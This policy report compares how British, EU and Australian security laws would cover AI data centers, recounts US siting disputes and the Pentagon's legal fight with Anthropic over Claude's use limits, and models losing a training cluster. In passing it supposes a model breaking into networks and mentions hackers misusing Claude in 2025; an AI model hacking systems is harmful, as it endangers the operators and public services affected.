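Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which Britain adopted to carry out an EU directive. Those regulations already bind cloud companies and important operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the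 House of Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on December 7, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported. The bill's main duties will start only after ministers make further regulations, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

A data center would come under the rules once the maximum power available to its computers reached 1 megawatt (MW). For an "enterprise" data center, which serves only the organization that owns or manages it, the threshold is 10 MW. Both are far below the 50 MW threshold in NERC's draft rules for the US grid. Britain has about 2,000 MW of data center capacity, and the government has chosen five zones that can support data centers of more than 500 MW, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). A 500 MW site would have the same basic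 duties as a 1 MW site, though regulators could expect more of it because the law requires "proportionate" measures.

A size threshold can miss important data centers, as the government's own example of the danger shows. In July 2022 two data centers serving a hospital trust failed in a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust had to spend an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. If the trust ran the data centers only for itself, the bill would probably not cover them, because few hospitals have close to 10 MW of computing. The trust could still have duties as a health provider, but the data centers' importance to patients would not count toward the threshold.

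The bill would require operators to manage security risks, limit the effects of incidents and keep their service running. They would have to send an initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both would go to the regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Operators would then have to warn customers the incident had probably harmed. The bill also covers near misses at data centers, so an operator might have to report a cooling failure that would have shut the site down on a hotter day.

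### Regulators, penalties and ministers' powers

Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centers day to day. It could demand information, enter sites, interview staff and order interim security measures. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, already oversees cloud companies and would also oversee managed service providers, which run other organizations' IT systems. In *Information Commissioner's response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the office welcomed the chance to examine high-risk companies before problems occur, instead of mostly reacting afterward.

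As introduced, the bill set maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. A company that defied a national security order from a minister could be fined up to 10% of its turnover.

Ministers could give such orders to regulated companies or their regulators when a threat to computer systems endangered national security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) specify that an order must be necessary and proportionate. The power clearly suits an attack on a data center. A minister might also use it against a model that was breaking into networks. It would be harder to justify using it to stop a model that gave good advice on making a biological weapon, since such advice does not threaten computer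 systems.

In August 2026 the UK government suggested further measures, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

### Training sites and rented space

A site used only for AI training would probably come under the British rules. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, defines a data center as a structure for housing and running equipment used to provide "information technology services". Its enterprise category expressly includes data centers that serve only their owner, which weakens any objection from a developer that a training cluster provides no service to anyone. A cluster for frontier models would also easily exceed the category's 10 MW threshold. British law would therefore treat the cluster as an essential service even if a week-long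 outage had no effect outside the company.

If the developer rents space in someone else's building, the data center duties fall on the building's operator. The operator must protect the systems its own service relies on, such as power, cooling and door controls. A hacker could copy model weights through the tenant's network without touching those systems. Operators would also have to report other incidents with a significant effect in the UK. These might include a theft of weights, but the operator might never find out about the theft.

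The tenant could have duties of its own if it provides a "cloud computing service". Such a service gives customers remote, on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, including software, that can grow or shrink with demand. Selling access to a model over the internet seems to fit this definition, although it was not written with AI models in mind. A tenant that only trains models does not fit, because customers have no access to its computers. The cloud rules apply to foreign companies that serve the UK but exempt small businesses, generally those with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets.

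The bill, as introduced, would also let regulators designate a company as a critical supplier if a failure of its computer systems could disrupt a regulated service and the disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. This is close to the British regime for suppliers to banks, but it would also cover energy, health and transport. This part of the bill fits AI services best because designation depends on what customers would lose if the supplier failed, though a regulator would first have to find out who relied on a model.

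### The October 2026 amendment on AI

The government decided that these powers might not be enough for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament on October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said ministers were considering how the bill could address "AI cyber and loss of control risks", and gave the reporting of near misses as an example. The government tabled an amendment a week later, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

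Critics think the amendment covers much more than incident reports. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that ministers would gain wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on foreign models, which developers might withhold. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

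Those delays occurred before the amendment, so they cannot show how much delay it would add. But the objection does reveal a weakness in Britain's position. Although Ofcom can inspect a building in London, a developer in California that dislikes British rules can stop serving British customers, including any hospitals that rely on its model.

### Evidence from Britain's existing rules

Nobody can yet judge the bill's effect on data centers. The 2018 regulations have a mixed record. An official review in 2020 found that regulated organizations were improving their security, but too slowly. A second review in 2022 found that they had reported only 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. Regulators complained of reading in the press about serious incidents that nobody had properly reported to them.

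The low numbers are partly due to a narrow reporting duty. Organizations had to report an incident only if it substantially disrupted service, so they would not have had to report a thief who copied files and left everything running. The bill would extend the duty to serious security breaches that cause no immediate disruption, which could include the theft of model weights.

More reports will help only if regulators can act on them. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee called the bill's scope "limited" and urged the government to give regulators enough staff and money, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The Lords had defeated the government the previous month by voting for regular reviews of whether the law was working.

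### The EU: types and sizes of company

The EU has already replaced the directive behind Britain's 2018 regulations with NIS2, which took effect in January 2023. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* describes the British bill as "a much more limited overhaul".

NIS2 regulates companies rather than individual buildings. It lists types of provider, including cloud and data center companies, and generally covers those with at least 50 employees or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets. It sets no threshold in megawatts. Large cloud and data center companies are "essential entities", which authorities can inspect without evidence of noncompliance. Medium-sized ones are usually "important entities", which authorities mostly inspect after receiving such evidence.

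Companies in both groups must manage risks to their systems, including physical risks, and plan for backups and recovery. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be personally liable for failures. A company has 24 hours to give an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notice and usually a month after that to file a final report. National laws must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

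The preamble to NIS2 excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes, so an in-house training cluster would not by itself bring a developer under the directive. But if the developer also sells access to its models and counts as a cloud provider, it has to protect all the systems it uses for its operations, including the cluster.

A 2024 regulation sets out what cloud and data center companies must report. A cloud company must report any complete outage of more than 30 minutes and any incident that has exposed, or could expose, its trade secrets to theft. Those secrets would normally include unpublished model weights. The trade secret rule covers only a company's own secrets, so it would not require a landlord to report the theft of a tenant's weights.

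The EU's Critical Entities Resilience directive, a companion to NIS2, covers dangers such as storms, sabotage and terrorism. It required governments to identify their critical entities by July 17, 2026. They had to consider how many users rely on a service, how far other sectors depend on it, how long a disruption would matter and what alternatives exist. These are the right criteria for judging an AI service. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 already covers that sector's physical and digital security. A data center company that a government identifies as critical becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size.

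In January 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to NIS2 that it said would make compliance easier for about 28,700 companies. Member states had until October 2024 to write the original directive into national law, but 19 of the 27 had still not fully done so in May 2025, when the Commission sent them formal warnings. Any early comparison of security before and after NIS2 would therefore have to allow for different starting dates across Europe.

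### Australia: whose data the site holds

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act of 2018 regulates particular assets, which since 2021 have included some used for data storage and processing. Broadly, a commercial provider's data center qualifies, whatever its size, if it serves a government body or handles "business critical data" for the operator of another critical asset, such as a hospital or power grid. This data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run the critical asset.

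The provider must also know that it has such a customer. The act therefore requires critical operators to take reasonable steps to tell a provider that it is handling their business critical data. This uncovers dependence with little effort, since a hospital, for example, knows what it has bought, while the data center may not know that it is handling such data. The same rule could work for AI if operators also had to say which model they used and how long they could manage without it.

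A site that only trained its owner's models would normally fall outside the act, whatever its size, because it would serve no such customer. A developer that rented data center space to run a model for an Australian hospital might qualify as a data processing provider. But the act covers assets used "wholly or primarily" for the services it describes, and it is unclear how that test applies to servers that a hospital shares with millions of casual users.

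Australia requires owners of covered data centers to register them and maintain a program for managing cyber, physical, staff and supply risks. Owners must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts essential services, and within 72 hours if it is less severe. Ordinary fines are small by British or European standards. In 2025 the maximum for a company without a risk program was about A$330,000 per breach.

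The government's emergency powers are much stronger. If an incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defense or security and no other law offers an effective response, the minister can authorize officials to order a company to act. An individual who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. If the company is unwilling or unable to respond to a cyberattack, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, can work directly on the company's computers. The Prime Minister and the defense minister must both agree to this intervention.

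This would be useful if a data center's owner could not remove hackers from its systems. It would be less useful for a faulty AI model, because government specialists are unlikely to know how to repair a model they did not build. If the model ran on servers in Virginia, the specialists could not reach them.

In 2022 hackers stole personal data on nearly ten million people from the Australian telecom company Optus, and on a similar number from the health insurer Medibank. The government concluded that the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act did not clearly cover systems that held customers' data but did not run the main service. In 2024 Parliament extended the act to many such systems and let ministers issue emergency orders after physical disasters, not only cyberattacks. It is too soon to judge whether these changes have made data centers more secure.

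### How the three laws compare

The British column describes the bill as introduced.

| | Britain: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | EU: NIS2 | Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit covered | Data center, with duties on its operator; also cloud companies and critical suppliers | Company | Asset, with duties on the company responsible for it |
| Trigger | 1 MW, or 10 MW for in-house sites | Type of service and company size | Government customers, or critical operators' data |
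| Main duty | Manage security risks and keep the service running | Manage risks to all systems used for operations or services | Register and maintain a risk program |
| First incident report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 or 72 hours, depending on severity |
| Main sanction | Up to £17 million or 4% of turnover | Ceiling of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities | About A$330,000 per breach in 2025; prison for defying emergency orders |
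| Developer's own site, used only for training | Probably covered | Only if the company is covered for another reason | Normally not covered |
| Developer serving models from rented space | Probably, as a cloud company | Probably, as a cloud company | Possibly, depending on its customers |
| Status | Not yet law | In force, with late adoption by many countries | In force; amended in 2024 |

Australian law comes closest to regulating a data center according to who would be harmed if it failed. The British threshold is the easiest to apply, but it could lead Ofcom to regulate a large training cluster while a small site that hospitals depend on went unregulated. NIS2 is better suited to a fault in software shared by many data centers, because its duties cover a company's systems wherever they are.

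All three laws protect the continuity of digital services and the security of the systems and data behind them, but none makes coverage depend on what a model can do. A company serving a harmless translation model would have much the same duties as one serving a model able to find serious software flaws, if their sites, sizes and customers were alike. A regulator might demand stronger protection for the second model because it is a more attractive target, but none of the laws requires the regulator to test the model. The EU deals with dangerous capabilities separately, in its AI Act. Britain's October amendment could bring model testing into its security law, depending on the regulations that follow.

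These laws also barely address harm from a model that is working normally. The hackers who misused Claude in 2025, for example, did not have to break into Anthropic's systems or interrupt its service. Under all three laws, a victim in a regulated sector might have had to report the attack, but Anthropic probably would not have.

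## Who gets a say: siting disputes and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People who pay for a public work can usually object to its location at a hearing, complain about its price and vote out the officials responsible for it. Critical infrastructure policy gives most of this influence to the state, which decides what to protect and what to ask of the owner. Two US disputes over AI show how much it matters who has that influence. Residents have fought companies over where to build data centers, and Anthropic has fought the Pentagon over how the military may use its models.

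### Faster permits, federal land and power bills

In January 2025, President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to look for federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) required developers to pay for the power infrastructure they needed. It also called for "strong community support" and directed officials to favor sites near communities that wanted a data center.

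President Trump revoked that order in July 2025. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, is meant to speed up federal permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power. It also directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support to qualifying projects, but does not call for community support.

The Energy Department has identified 16 federal sites for AI data centers. One is the Portsmouth site in Pike County, Ohio. The Japanese investor SoftBank and its energy company plan to build 10,000 MW of data centers there and 10,000 MW of new generation, at least 9,200 MW of it from natural gas, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026). In April 2026 a data center near Richmond, Virginia, became the first to join FAST-41, a federal program that sets a public timetable for a project's permits but does not waive environmental review.

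The White House has also tried to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and pay for the grid upgrades. The pledge does not by itself entitle a household to a refund if its bill rises, although the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes the promises as requirements. State regulators still decide how utilities divide most of the costs among customers.

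Data Center Frontier concludes that Washington now treats data centers as "strategic infrastructure". That describes the policy well, but none of these measures depends on a critical infrastructure designation or on a forecast of how losing a data center would affect the country.

### What a host community gains and loses

If a training cluster outside a town disappeared, most residents would notice no change in any service they use, whereas losing the waterworks would leave them without safe tap water within hours. But they live with the cluster's construction traffic, noise, demand for water and power, and sometimes the exhaust from its gas turbines.

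The main local benefit is money. The Department of Energy points out that data centers paid Loudoun County, Virginia, more than $875 million in taxes in one year, and that tax revenue linked to a data center helped fund bonuses of more than $50,000 for teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana. If its data centers closed, Loudoun would be in serious trouble because of the hole in its budget, not because its residents needed the computing.

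Most of the jobs are temporary. The department expects the Portsmouth site to create 10,000 construction jobs and just over 2,000 permanent ones, or about 200 permanent jobs per 1,000 MW. It also credits the industry with supporting 74,000 jobs in Virginia, an estimate the state's legislative auditors published in 2024. The auditors found that most of the economic benefit came from construction, and that Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers had cost $928 million in one year.

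The statutory test does not include these local burdens, so a cluster could rate high in national importance while making its neighbors worse off. Designation would not entitle those neighbors to compensation.

### Opposition and moratoriums

Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of US data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Its total for the following three months was $98 billion. These figures are the announced costs of whole projects, many of which may go ahead later. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, used a stricter measure and counted at least 25 projects canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

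A local refusal often moves a project instead of ending it. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to annex the site of a large data center complex called Project Blue, and the developer pursued the project outside the city limits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a data center project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi. Memphis residents still breathe the same air but cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who approved the project.

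AI Now wants a national moratorium on new data centers while states and towns write rules. More than 200 environmental groups have also called for one, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a halt until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Three Indigenous groups want a three-year moratorium on tribal lands. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centers, but the governor vetoed it.

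A national moratorium would stop developers from moving to the town with the weakest rules. It would also stop projects in places that want them, and might push some abroad, where US security rules would be harder to enforce.

People who want more data centers have their own reasons to seek consent. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) argues that policymakers and technology companies must win public support for the United States to keep its lead in AI. On this view, overriding a town may save a few months on one project but make later ones harder to build. However, this argument protects communities only when their resistance can hold up construction, so it would do little for a small town that can't.

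### Whether critical status limits records, protest or zoning

Critical infrastructure status can restrict public access to some information. When a company voluntarily gives DHS information about the security of critical infrastructure, 6 U.S.C. 673 exempts that information from the Freedom of Information Act. If DHS shares it with a state or city, state and local records laws cannot force its release either. Texas Government Code 418.181 makes documents confidential if they identify the technical details of critical infrastructure's vulnerabilities to terrorism.

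These laws are suited to records such as a plan of a data center's door locks, but they do not cover everything a resident might ask about, such as the building's water use. The federal law lets governments obtain the same facts in other ways, so a company could not hide the figures in a city's water bills by sending a copy to DHS. A cautious city lawyer might still read the exemption broadly, and the resident would then have to appeal or sue.

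So far, ordinary business secrecy has been a bigger obstacle. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from a newspaper, arguing that it was a trade secret. The city relented in 2022, and the records showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water. In the Tucson dispute, some local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. The federal government has moved toward more disclosure. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in April 2026 the Energy Information Administration was preparing a mandatory survey of data centers' energy use.

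Protesters face a more serious risk from state law. Oklahoma passed a law in 2017 that punishes trespass on critical infrastructure with a fine of at least $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both. If the trespasser intends to impede operations, the crime is a felony with a fine of at least $10,000, a year in prison, or both. An organization that conspires with the trespasser can be fined ten times as much. The law's original list included dams, refineries and telephone switching offices but not data centers. A federal designation would not add data centers, because the state law uses its own list. But it would give legislators an easy reason to extend that list, and residents who blocked a construction entrance could face much heavier penalties than those for ordinary trespass.

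Critical infrastructure designation does not directly affect zoning. Congress has overridden local land-use decisions for some industries through specific laws. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, at 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7), leaves the siting of cell towers to local governments but forbids decisions that effectively prohibit wireless service. The Natural Gas Act lets an approved pipeline company take private land through eminent domain. No comparable federal law covers data centers.

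Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on federal land. AI Now would bar private data centers from that land. Failing that, it would require any data center there to be publicly owned and used for public research, which would make it a public work in the ordinary sense. AI Now would also require local approval for any project that draws on local water or regional power lines.

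President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws tells officials not to propose overriding state rules on data centers, except through "generally applicable permitting reforms". AI Now worries about that exception and wants Congress to state clearly that a President cannot use emergency powers to set aside local zoning.

### The bailout argument

AI Now also warns that the government has begun to bail out the AI industry. It cites tax breaks, direct investment in AI companies, help with exports, and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft.

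AI Now defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, but most of its examples are subsidies for a fast-growing industry. Heavy subsidies can still make a later rescue more likely, because the government acquires a stake in the companies, and workers, lenders and power plants come to depend on those companies.

A critical infrastructure label could strengthen a facility owner's case for a government bailout, since the owner could argue that officials had already declared its service essential. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" the industry's borrowing, but she soon said that OpenAI was not seeking this. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, saying that the country had several frontier developers and others would replace one that failed.

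Sacks's reply uses the same reasoning as the statutory test, which gives little weight to a company with good substitutes. His reply would be less convincing if several developers failed together because they had borrowed from the same lenders and bought from each other.

An essential service can keep running without its current shareholders. The California utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 and kept supplying electricity throughout. A government that feared losing an AI service could lend enough to keep the data centers running while a court sold the company, and let investors take the loss. AI Now recommends attaching enforceable public conditions to any federal investment. Officials could negotiate those conditions much more easily before a crisis than during one.

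### The Pentagon's terms for Claude

In siting disputes, the public competes mostly with companies for a say. In their dispute over Claude, the Pentagon and Anthropic each claimed the right to decide how the military could use the model, and neither proposed to share that decision with the public.

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

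Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

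The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. The Pentagon treated this as a demand for a veto over operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

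Both sides had a point. An officer cannot wait for a company's lawyer during an attack. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the law has not caught up with the technology, and the people whose data the military might analyze had no part in the negotiation. Congress could have settled the surveillance question for every supplier by passing a law.

### Threats and measures

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

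Anthropic refused. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government later conceded that no law supported the ban on all business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary of the case, the Justice Department told the court that one of the designations would not stop contractors from using Claude for nonmilitary work. But contractors had already read Hegseth's broader order, and several law firms had advised clients to reconsider their dealings with the company. Anthropic told the court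 that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

The government kept working with Anthropic in other ways. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because they rested on different laws. It went to the federal court in San Francisco over the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security.

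Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or secretly subvert it. Lin found that openly stating a position in a contract negotiation was not sabotage or secret subversion. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company due process. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

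The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Whitford, 2026), dissented.

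The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. Section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while section 3252 requires an adversary. The findings about Claude are also compatible, because training can make a model refuse certain tasks even if its developer can't access it later. But the courts disagreed directly about why the government acted, and only a higher court can resolve that.

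On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The request was still pending in November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The designation under section 4713 stands in the meantime.

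### Indispensable supplier or security risk

A government tries to keep a supplier it considers indispensable and to remove one it considers a security risk. At the same meeting, Hegseth threatened either to make Anthropic keep supplying the Pentagon or to remove it as a supplier, and Lin treated this as evidence that he did not really fear sabotage.

The two fears can coexist, because the more the military relies on one model, the more damage its developer could do by withholding or altering it. But the remedies conflict, since compelling the developer to supply the model deepens the dependence that excluding the developer is meant to end. The statutory test for critical infrastructure covers only the harm from losing an asset, so officials cannot use it to decide whether to trust the supplier.

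The government's conduct is evidence of how much it needed Claude. The Treasury removed Claude within a week, and several other agencies cut off access within days, apparently without serious harm to public services. The Pentagon gave itself six months to do the same, which suggests it depended more on Claude but expected to replace it. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from.

| Law | What the government may do | Main condition | Role in the dispute |
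|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511 | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | The order promotes the national defense | Threatened |
| Military Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant if the owner refuses | Congress has authorized the purchase, and national security requires prompt delivery | Not invoked |
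| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Used; district court ruled it unlawful |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Exclude a supplier from purchases of information technology | Any person might sabotage or manipulate the product | Used; appeals court upheld it |

A critical infrastructure designation would matter most under the Defense Production Act, which counts "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" as part of the national defense. After an attack, officials could try to use the act to put a hospital's AI service ahead of other customers, even if the armed forces did not need the model. Designation would make it easier to argue that the act applies. Willfully violating the act can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

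It is less clear that the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Federal rules let a company reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item requested. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to accept every lawful request would be a new product. The Pentagon could have replied that "terms of sale" refers to matters such as price and payment, and that it wanted a model Anthropic already had. No court has decided the question for AI. The act also expires periodically unless Congress renews it.

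Without a statute, the President would have little power to compel supply. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

### The public-utility alternative

Utility law divides control differently, because the public can usually take part in the hearings where regulators set a utility's terms. US telephone law illustrates the main duties of a utility. Carriers must provide service on reasonable request, charge just and reasonable rates, and avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers (47 U.S.C. 201 and 202). They also generally need the regulator's approval before they stop serving a community (section 214).

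Some legal scholars want to apply these ideas to AI. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman suggest rules for fair access to AI's underlying layers, such as cloud computing, and limits on companies that own several layers. AI Now also favors separating cloud companies from model developers. A cloud company that develops its own model has a reason to give rival developers worse terms, and a critical infrastructure designation would not change that incentive.

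Regulating AI facilities as utilities might disappoint both Anthropic and the towns. A duty to serve would make it harder for Anthropic to refuse a lawful use, although a regulator might approve its restrictions after a public hearing if they applied equally to all customers. The duty would not oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Residents near a proposed data center might get a hearing on whether the region needed it, as they often do for power plants. But some states let an energy siting board override local zoning, so a town could also lose its power to block the data center.

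Safety is the most serious objection. A developer must be able to cut off someone who uses its model to hack hospitals, often before anyone can prove a crime. Fair-access rules could allow this, but a company that had to justify each refusal might act more slowly. Price regulation would also fit badly. Utility regulators often take most of a year to set rates, which is too slow for AI models. Several frontier developers also compete with one another, and a regulator that guaranteed them a fair return might protect them from newcomers and make customers pay for data centers nobody needed.

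A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems. Congress could leave prices unregulated and require large AI providers to publish their terms, give critical operators several months' notice before withdrawing a model, and restore service to those operators first after an outage. The notice requirement would need an exception for emergency safety cutoffs. Such a rule would have given an agency that relied on Claude some protection if Anthropic had withdrawn the model, but none against the President's order to stop using it.

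## The same tests applied to a training cluster, a serving fleet and a weight store

The rules covered so far can conflict when applied to the same company. To show where, this section applies them to a hypothetical AI developer with a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) training cluster, twenty smaller sites that serve its models to customers, and a small system that stores its model weights.

### The imagined developer

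A gigawatt cluster is realistic in late 2026. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the New Carlisle site Amazon runs for Anthropic could supply about 1,037 MW to its computers in November. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824 MW. The institute works partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

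Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, multiples of the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so one million is a reasonable round number for a gigawatt. The imagined developer has 1.6 million, including its serving sites. For comparison, Epoch guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million at the end of 2025.

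| Quantity | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | 1,000 MW for computers, 1,200 MW with cooling and other overhead; 1 million H100-equivalents | Close to the largest sites of November 2026 |
| Serving fleet | 20 sites of 30 MW each (36 MW with overhead); 600,000 H100-equivalents in total | A guess, since small sites are hard to track |
| Weight store | 20 kilowatts | A guess, enough for a few ordinary server racks |
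| Model | 10 trillion weights at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes | An online guess about Anthropic's Mythos |
| Useful speed | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H100-equivalent | About 40% of an H100's peak |
| Price of computing | $2 per H100-equivalent per hour | A round number for illustration |
| Training run | 120 days on the whole cluster, which fails on day 60 | Chosen for illustration |
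| Saved copies of the run | Every hour on site; once a day to a distant site | Chosen for illustration |
| Peak demand for serving | 85% of capacity | Leaves 15 points spare |

The guess about Mythos comes from a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Several of these numbers could be off by a factor of two or more. Most of the conclusions below would still hold, and the exceptions are noted.

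### Losing the training cluster

A training run can survive the loss of its computers because engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of everything the run needs to resume, including the weights, the running averages used to adjust them, and the run's place in the training data. After a failure, engineers load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since. They need to do this often. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

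If the imagined cluster loses power but its storage survives, the developer loses at most an hour of work, and half an hour on average. Half an hour on a million H100-equivalents costs about $1 million.

If a fire or missile also destroys the storage, the developer has to restart from the copy at the distant site. A full checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone. At 14 bytes per weight, it would take up 140 terabytes and need about three hours to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link. With one such transfer a day, the developer would lose about 15 hours of work on average and 27 at worst, worth $30 million to $54 million. If it had never sent a copy away, it would lose all 60 days of work, worth about $2.9 billion. A daily copy costs little compared with that loss, so the developer has a strong reason to make one even if no regulator requires it.

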